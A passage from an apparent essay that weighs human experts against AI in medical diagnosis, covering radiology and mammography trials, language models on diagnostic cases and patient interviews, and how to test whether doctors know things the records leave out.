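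The other mistake is to ignore that the radiologist and the AI share some of the same information. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. The radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% probability, while the AI gives 30% based on the same shadow. Since 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction alone is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise her estimate, to about 59% if *b* is 0.26. But her estimate already accounts for the shadow, so the only new information is that the AI's estimate is lower than hers, which should lower her own.

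Real radiologists behaved like the one in this example. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas the ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap should distort the radiologist's response to the AI:

| Expected response to the AI | Share of cases | Change in distance from the panel's answer |
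|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by the number of cases. The estimates of *b* and *d* assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture what she saw in the X-ray, but the finding that the AI's advice made some answers worse does not require this assumption.

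Practice might reduce both mistakes. The radiologists received instructions, a video and 50 examples of the AI's output, but they had little chance to learn when the AI was right and they were wrong. We shouldn't expect them to have good intuition about when to trust it, given Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would gain from the AI, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

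### Why most cases should go to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues found few cases in which the best choice was a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its advice improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and its advice made their answers worse. If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement perfectly, a hospital would let the AI handle the clearest cases by itself, to save time, and show its predictions to a radiologist for all the others.

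The right division of work also depends on someone's judgement of how bad a missed diagnosis is. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case. From radiologists' follow-up decisions, they estimated that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed case. On these figures, the AI should read nearly every case for cloudy areas in the lungs if a missed case costs less than $100. If a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per case compared with having them read everything.

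These calculations consider one condition at a time, although an X-ray can show several. Radiologists may also behave differently if they know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would presumably take a larger share of the cases.

### When assistance works better

AI seems to help more reliably with broken bones. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that assistance usually raised doctors' sensitivity and left their specificity about the same. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled studies of CT scans, which build a three-dimensional image from many X-rays:

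| Reader | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 7 | 83% | 93% |
| People with AI | 3 | 88% | 93% |
| AI alone | 29 | 89% | 92% |

On these figures, AI brought people up to about its own level but no further. The comparison is weak, because only three studies covered assisted readers and each group of studies had different patients. But *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study at several hospitals in which radiologists with AI were more accurate (97.6%) than two AI systems working alone (92.2% and 92.7%).

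The difference may be because a doctor can often check a suspected fracture by looking again at the place the software has marked. The fracture review likewise describes AI as a safety net against overlooking something. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists received only a list of probabilities, which they had to weigh against their own.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills it is meant to support, as Recht feared. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so some other change may explain the drop.

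### Rare conditions

People can learn from few examples, which suggests they should keep an advantage on diseases that rarely appear in training data. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz argued that his colleagues would remain necessary because they know the "long tail" of diseases that are each uncommon but together affect many patients. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 79 chest conditions, using the answers the same 227 radiologists had given without AI.

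The researchers compared the radiologists with two kinds of software. CheXpert had learned from X-rays labelled for particular conditions and could predict only 12 of the 79. CheXzero had learned without such labels, from more than 377,000 X-rays and their written reports. To test for a condition, the researchers gave CheXzero two phrases, one for the condition being present and one for it being absent, and it scored how well each matched the image. This meant it could try to detect any condition that someone could describe in words.

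The measure was concordance, the chance that a reader ranks two patients in the same order as the panel of specialists does. As with the AUC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reader | Conditions covered | Average concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 |

With random guesses for the other 67 conditions, CheXpert's average would fall below 0.54. Those conditions made up more than 40% of all positive findings.

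The researchers also divided CheXpert's 12 conditions into three groups by how common they were. CheXpert did much worse on conditions that affected fewer than 2% of patients than on the others. The radiologists also did somewhat worse on rarer conditions, while CheXzero's performance depended less on how common a condition was. CheXzero did better than the radiologists in all three groups.

CheXpert's results match what the experience model predicts for software with few relevant examples. CheXzero's results are also compatible with the model, but they show that software can be familiar with a rare disease. A condition that appears in one X-ray in a thousand would appear about 377 times in CheXzero's training images. A radiologist who read 5,000 chest X-rays a year would need 75 years to see that many cases. Reports also describe rare diseases partly in the same words as common ones, so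 what the software learns about one condition may help with another. In terms of the error formula, a new disease can lie close to the span of past cases even if few of them were examples of it. People may still learn more from each example, but here that did not make up for having seen far fewer.

The evidence against the long-tail argument is weaker than the averages suggest. A condition that affects 1% of patients would occur in only about three of 324 people. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel put no patient's probability above 50%, so the test mostly compared how readers ranked patients who probably did not have the condition. Concordance also counts a tie as half right, so a radiologist who correctly rules out a disease in everyone, giving each patient the same tiny probability, scores 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues report that some of their conclusions change if they use distance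 from the panel's probability instead, though they consider that measure misleading for rare diseases. They also point out that a hospital can't learn from a good ranking where to set the threshold for action, which is especially hard to choose when a disease is rare.

### A trial of breast screening

Both chest X-ray studies used opinions as the correct answers, but breast screening can be tested against later diagnoses, because women who have cancer are usually diagnosed eventually. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays).

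In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious features. The trial therefore compares radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, rather than AI alone with a person.

| | Radiologists using AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
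| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

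The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. Screening with AI therefore found many more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. On the other hand, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for those that had not.

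AI helped the Swedish radiologists but not those in the chest X-ray experiment, perhaps because the Swedish software divided the work as well as giving advice. The Swedish trial can't separate the effects of these two functions.

### Software that reads alone

The strongest recent evidence on AI reading scans without a radiologist comes from British breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. The team, from Google and several hospitals and universities, compared the software with the first of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening, so they could also count cancers that nobody had noticed at the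 time.

| | AI alone | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The sensitivities are lower than in Sweden because they include cancers found up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible on the first mammogram. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. For every 1,000 women, it would have recalled about ten more than the first reader did and found nearly two more cancers.

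The software's advantage was clearest for women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, while the first reader recalled 11.8%. At later visits, it flagged more cancers but also recalled more women than the human readers did. This would fit the theory if people use earlier mammograms better than the software does, for example to dismiss harmless features that have not changed, but the study didn't test whether they do.

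A person usually has the final say in British screening. A panel decides when the two readers disagree, and at some centres whenever either reader wants to recall a woman. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise the number of cancers detected by at least 17.7%. But *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that when 22 readers worked in pairs to decide 8,732 cases that needed a panel, the combined system was only about as good as two human readers. The panels wrongly overruled the AI on 93 cancers, most of which were hard to see.

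Those 93 cases resemble the underweighting in the chest X-ray experiment, but the panels also removed many of the software's false alarms. As with Meehl's broken legs, we can't conclude that the panels overruled the software too readily without knowing how often they were right to do so. Even without finding more cancers, the system would have reduced the number of readings by about 46%.

In a Spanish trial, software rated mammograms for risk and cleared the low-risk ones without a radiologist reading them. According to cancer.fr, 31,301 women took part, and the researchers applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the method required radiologists to read only about a third of the mammograms. It found 15% more cancers than double reading but also recalled nearly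 15% more women.

Screening services are starting to test such systems on a larger scale. A British trial with 700,000 women is examining whether software can replace the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara has had European certification since September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist.

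Results for other scans are more mixed. In one emergency department described in the systematic review of AI and human readers, software caught 64.4% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays, emergency doctors caught 49.2%, and an expert radiologist caught 83.9%. In another study, which used CT scans to establish the correct answers, a radiologist had higher sensitivity (92% against 82%) and specificity (88% against 69%) than the software.

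General AI models have recently come close to radiologists on difficult scans. In the first version of a test called Radiology's Last Exam, released in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly and the best model about 30%. On the 200 cases of the second version, the most accurate model almost matched the radiologists, The Decoder reports. The radiologists had a clearer lead on the main score, which deducts points for confident mistakes but not for answering "I don't know". They scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. This matters for any plan to divide cases between people and AI, because such plans rely on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

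### New hospitals and new machines

Software trained on one hospital's scans may do worse elsewhere, since other hospitals have different patients and equipment. A Thai system for chest X-rays was trained on 874,858 images from a single hospital. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that its average AUC was 0.994 on images from that hospital and 0.970 across 13 hospitals. Both figures are high, but the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%.

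Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's software at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect the women's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, but the new ones were from 2023. At the two services that ran the sites, the software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

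The software still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the threshold was now wrong. The Illinois parole tables went out of date when society changed, but a new machine may be enough to make mammogram software out of date. In the older British data, the software recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from one scanner and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer.

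Human readers don't need anyone to reset a threshold when the hospital buys a new scanner, although the London data suggest that the change in images or patients affected them too. A hospital that monitors the results can correct the software, but some errors take much longer to detect than others. Excess recalls were obvious within two weeks. Screening at the London sites found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and it would take years of follow-up to learn how many more the software had missed.

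## Language models and doctors on diagnostic cases

Software for breast screening can learn from biopsy results, but a language model learns medicine largely from what doctors have written. The theory must therefore explain how a model can beat doctors at diagnosis using knowledge that came from them.

Cunningham lists ways an imitator can beat the people it learns from, and specialisation is the most likely explanation here. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, points out that medicine is too vast for one person to master. Doctors therefore become generalists or specialists, whereas a language model combines a generalist's range with specialists' depth. Suppose there are ten specialties, and each specialist solves 80% of the difficult cases in her own field and 15% of those in other fields. She would solve 21.5% of an even mixture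 of these cases, while a model that imitated the right specialist every time would solve 80%.

A doctor's intuition also depends on which illnesses she has seen. In a talk described in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, the physician Adam Rodman explained that experts often reach a diagnosis faster than novices because they have learned "scripts" for diseases from experience. A doctor may have an excellent script for pneumonia but none for scurvy. Published case reports describe many diseases she will never see, and a language model can learn from far more of these reports than she could read.

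Diagnosis involves at least three tasks: naming the disease from a written case, deciding what to ask or test next, and finding out what matters from a live patient. By late 2026, language models were clearly better than generalist doctors at naming diseases from written cases, and at choosing questions and tests in simulations. With live patients, their best results were about the same as doctors'.

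### GPT-4 on six unpublished cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors with written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 senior doctors and 24 doctors in training, all in family, internal or emergency medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases. Graders scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their choice of next steps. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been released, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the answers.

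*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references had a median score of 76%, while those with only the references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors, like the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions, gained little from a tool that outscored them.

Six cases are too few to measure the model's lead precisely. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it, but the data were compatible with a lead of anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

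### Choosing questions and tests

Goh and colleagues' cases already included the test results, but Nori and colleagues made doctors and AI systems ask for them. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answered each request, and made up plausible results for tests that the file didn't mention. Another model graded the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

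The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. However, the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
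| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system, which in these tests had o3 play a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the others' work. The best human doctor scored 41%, lower than GPT-4o.

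One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

*Science* published newer results in October 2026, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. The figures here come from a Russian news report, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026). MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the 304 cases and GPT-5 alone solved 78.9%, so most of the lead over doctors came from the language model rather than the panel. Without a spending limit, the system's tests cost $5,431 per case, compared with $4,725 for the doctors' tests. With a strict budget, the cost fell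 to $1,303 and accuracy only to 79.6%.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient from the *Science* paper who kept falling, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. These links are all in the medical literature, but a neurologist, a surgeon and a dentist might each notice only part of the pattern.

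GPT-5 alone did barely better in 2026 than o3 alone did in 2025. Both models may have learned nearly all they can about such cases from doctors' writing, as Cunningham would expect of a knowledge-sharing model. Some of the remaining errors may also be grading mistakes. When doctors checked 112 of the automatic grades in the 2025 study, they disagreed with five and thought four of those were too strict.

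### References and specialists

Microsoft's 2025 comparison was unfair to the doctors because Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines or any other online source, to keep them from finding the published answers. In the newer study, doctors who could consult references and the internet solved 36.1% of the cases, while doctors without them solved 22.3%. If the two groups were otherwise similar, access to references closed about 14 points of a 61-point gap, so missing references explain less than a quarter of MAI-DxO's lead. They can't explain GPT-4's lead in the 2024 trial, where doctors had their usual resources.

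The choice of doctors may matter much more. Neither Microsoft study included specialists in the relevant diseases or teams of doctors, although a primary care doctor would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team instead. In the example of the ten specialties, sending every case to the right specialist would eliminate the model's lead.

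Choosing the right specialist is hard when the disease is unknown. A patient with scurvy, for example, might see a neurologist first because their legs are weak. Comparing the model with one generalist is also realistic where no specialists are nearby. The results therefore show that a model can be more useful than the doctor a patient is likely to see first, but not that it surpasses the medical profession's combined knowledge.

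The journal's cases also put doctors at a disadvantage because editors choose them for being difficult and instructive. If a symptom has a harmless cause in 99 of 100 patients, a doctor who assumes it is harmless will be right 99% of the time in her clinic but always wrong on cases chosen because they are exceptions. Every patient in Microsoft's 304 cases had a disease to diagnose, so the study couldn't measure how often an AI would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a serious disease. On 325 less selectively chosen cases, from patients admitted through emergency departments, MAI-DxO's lead over doctors was 34 percentage points (80.3% against 46.8%), down from 47.

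Memorisation explains little of the models' success. Most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones.

### From journal cases to emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the broadest comparison, and reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models from 2024. On 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s cases, this time with the information supplied at the start, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 52% of the time.

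Three of the experiments compared the model's answers to written cases with answers that doctors had given in earlier studies.

| Task | Cases | Measure | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis | 20, in four stages | Share of perfect scores | 98% | 35% (senior), 22% (in training) |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | Median score | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing Goh and colleagues' cases | 6 | Median score | 97% | 74% |

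Not all of these scores show that the model diagnosed patients better. The first measures how well someone documents their reasoning. On the same cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diseases that nobody should overlook. The model's lead on Goh and colleagues' six cases also fell just short of statistical significance.

Management decisions have no external answer to check against. A panel of 25 doctors wrote the scoring rules, so the model's score of 89% means that it came close to what those experts recommended. The doctors' scores come from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where they could use Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service, so a lack of references can't explain the 55-point gap. But allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap can't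 be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. For example, if a scoring system gives points for each sensible step, a model that writes a long answer may outscore a busy doctor who makes the same main decision.

The model also chose the next test to order in 136 of the journal's cases. It picked the right one 87.5% of the time, judged by what the patients' own doctors had done, but no other doctors attempted the task for comparison. In the fifth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's estimates of the chance of disease, before and after a test result, with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the model's. Some of that variation is probably noise, which a model trained on many people's writing can average out.

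The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two senior doctors in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from the AI. The table shows the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

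| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, after a first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The two doctors worked from the records and did not treat the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model's task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors are often more concerned with who needs help first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient.

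### The work behind a written case

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a clinician has already decided what belongs in a written case. A patient may talk for ten minutes about her sleep, her job, her sister's illness and a holiday. If the case report mentions only the holiday, the reader has a large clue to the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues accept that many tests of medical AI rely on clinicians to "clean up" the cases, so the tests may overstate how well a model would do with ordinary clinical data.

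The doctors and models in these studies read the same cases, so both worked from facts that someone else had already collected. As in Meehl's comparisons, the results show which of them combines recorded facts better, but not which would collect them better. A model could therefore lose its lead if it had to interview the patient itself.

A model that was slightly worse than a doctor at taking a history could still diagnose more accurately when patients arrive, but lose that lead by the time they are admitted. Suppose that nobody can diagnose a patient without certain key facts, and that a doctor or model with those facts is as accurate as in the emergency study. For every 100 patients from whom the better doctor obtained the key facts, the model would need to obtain them from 82 on arrival and 97 on admission to match that doctor's accuracy.

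Microsoft's simulation removes some of the clinician's help, because the doctor or AI has to choose the questions. But the answers still come from a file that doctors wrote in clinical language. Someone who asks the simulation about a rash gets a medical description of it, whereas a real patient may not have noticed the rash or may think it is an insect bite.

The emergency records lacked a different part of the help, because nobody had edited them to teach a lesson. Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Nurses and doctors had still chosen what to write down. If the model depended especially heavily on their choices, we would expect its lead to grow as they added notes, but its lead over the better doctor fell from 12 points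 on arrival to 3 on admission. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because later notes also contain test results that make the diagnosis easier for everyone.

### Patients who tell their own story

Interviewing a patient is a stricter test for an AI than reading a written case. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text. In studies with actors as patients, it diagnosed better than primary care doctors, but the doctors also had to interview by text, which they seldom do in practice.

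*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient typed answers to its questions up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched in case the conversation became unsafe. AMIE couldn't examine the patients or see their medical records. Eight weeks later, researchers used those records to establish the final diagnosis for the 98 who had kept their appointments.

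AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one, or something very close, for 90% of patients. Its first suggestion was right for 56%. Graders who didn't know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the doctors'. They rated the doctors' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

No clinician had selected the facts for AMIE, so its success can't be due to a prepared case. It seems to have collected most of what it needed, since the graders found its questions about past illnesses inadequate for two patients, about family history for four and about medication for one.

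The comparison with the doctors is harder to interpret, because they had more information. They could examine the patient, consult the medical records and read AMIE's conversation, including its suggested diagnoses. In 44 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they had been able to read AMIE's material before the appointment, so we don't know how good their lists of diagnoses would have been without it.

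AMIE's suggestions could also have influenced the diagnoses the researchers scored it against. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the researchers often had to rely on what the doctor concluded at the appointment. If AMIE's suggestion had led the doctor to a wrong diagnosis, that suggestion would have counted as correct. This can't account for most of the result, since AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

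Each patient had one main complaint, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. A primary care doctor should have good scripts for the visits that remained. Across the studies, the AI's lead is largest on rare and puzzling cases, smaller on emergency patients and absent at this clinic. The experience model predicts this pattern, but the studies also differ in how much the doctors knew about the patient, which could produce it too.

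Speaking to a patient seems harder for AI than exchanging text. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care doctors with an AI system that used live sound and video, across 120 telehealth consultations. The doctors did as well as the system or better on every measure. They scored 84% for their lists of diagnoses and the system scored 73%, although with only 30 consultations per group the difference could be due to chance. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in asking thoroughly about past illnesses and other symptoms. When a model is given a written case, a clinician has already asked those questions.

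Larger studies with the public haven't yet tested whether AI can diagnose people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), for example, was offered to 5,960 American adults and found that people felt better prepared for a medical visit after using a specialised AI system than after using a less guided chatbot.

Microsoft plans a closer test at a medical centre in Boston. Antipov reports that patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and specialists will compare its conclusions with the doctors' independent decisions. This independence would avoid the main problem with the AMIE comparison.

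### Recorded consultations

One could reply to the objection about written cases that models no longer need a clinician to write them. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, AI programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The recording includes the patient's remarks about her sleep and her sister, even if the doctor would have left them out. Brodeur and colleagues propose using such recordings to study how AI performs on unedited consultations, but they haven't yet done so.

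A recording includes details the doctor might have left out of her notes, but it still depends on what she asks. If she never asks about travel, the patient may not mention a recent holiday. The recording also misses anything she sees or feels but doesn't say aloud. The AMIE team suggests that scribes could capture the patient's tone of voice and any examination findings the doctor speaks aloud, which would turn some of what only she knows into data.

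Recordings could be even more useful for training. If developers linked them to later diagnoses, a model could learn which remarks tend to precede a disease, including remarks that doctors consider irrelevant. It would then learn from what happened to patients as well as from what doctors wrote about them. Selective labels would still be a problem, because a disease that no doctor tested for may never appear as a diagnosis.

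## Why the advantage may reverse when people know more than the data record

Recording a consultation helps an algorithm by turning some of the doctor's private information into data. Without such recordings, private information may give people the advantage. People may also do better when the correct answer depends on what they think or feel, or when the decision depends on how much they value each outcome. Better records can remove the advantage from private information, but they can't make an algorithm better than you at judging whether you find a joke funny.

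### Private information

An example with invented numbers shows how the advantage can reverse. Suppose the truth about a case is *x* + γ*z*, where *x* is what the records contain and *z* is what they leave out, such as how a patient looks when she walks in. *x* and *z* are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so γ² measures how much the unrecorded part matters compared with the recorded part.

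The human sees both *x* and *z*, but she gives *x* only a fraction *b* of its correct weight and adds noise with variance *s*². Her expected squared error is (1 − *b*)² + *s*². The algorithm weights *x* correctly but does not receive *z*, so its expected squared error is γ².

| | *b* | *s*² | γ² | Human's error | Algorithm's error | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak intuition, little unrecorded | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
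| Good intuition, much unrecorded | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.086 |
| The same human, after a recorded conversation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.033 |

In the last row, the algorithm gets most of *z* from a recorded conversation, leaving only 0.05 unseen. It again predicts better than the human, whose accuracy hasn't changed.

The illustration favours the human because it assumes she uses *z* perfectly, but in the second row she would still be slightly ahead if she captured only a tenth of *z*'s effect. The Minnesota counsellors interviewed students but predicted grades no better than a formula, so either the interviews revealed little that mattered, or noise and wrong weights in the counsellors' judgements cancelled the benefit.

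The last column gives the error from combining both forecasts with ideal weights. In the first row, the human's error is more than six times the algorithm's, yet adding her forecast to the algorithm's could still reduce its error by a quarter, a benefit that comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal.

### A test for knowledge outside the record

*Auditing for Human Expertise* describes a test that can detect when experts, such as doctors deciding whom to admit to hospital, know something that the data record leaves out.

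1. Pair each patient with another whose recorded facts are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the mistakes in the doctors' actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and swap the two decisions if it lands heads. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. If the actual decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors probably used information outside the record.

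If the doctors knew nothing more than the record, they would be choosing at random when they admitted one of two patients with identical records. Swapping the two decisions would then be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. It counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

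| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With a threshold of 2, the score caught nearly as many serious cases as the doctors, with far fewer unnecessary admissions. But the doctors also knew things that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the patient they admitted was the one who had the bad outcome. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score.

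The result shows that the doctors knew more than the nine facts, but a richer medical record might contain everything they used. Admission may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in hospital may get urgent treatment that an identical patient at home would not get, which would make the decision to admit look correct. The researchers think this problem is limited because specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided on treatment, and because the data included patients who had to return to hospital.

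### Choosing which questions to ask

A doctor can also ask each patient different questions, which might compensate for knowing fewer facts overall. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) models this advantage. The algorithm receives answers to the same long list of yes-or-no questions for everyone, while the human evaluator learns fewer facts but can choose them to suit the person. For example, dizziness may mean something different in a patient who mentions that he is fasting.

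The value of context is how much facts outside the standard record can improve a patient's result, compared with an evaluation based only on standard information. This value can be large. Suppose the severity of an illness is +*c* if a standard fact matches one particular extra fact, and −*c* if it doesn't. Without the extra fact, the best estimate is 0, but one question about that fact reveals the severity exactly.

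Iakovlev and Liang prove that if a patient has no idea beforehand which extra facts matter or what they imply, the expected value of context approaches zero as the number of possible facts grows. This is true even if the conversation always reveals the facts that help that patient most.

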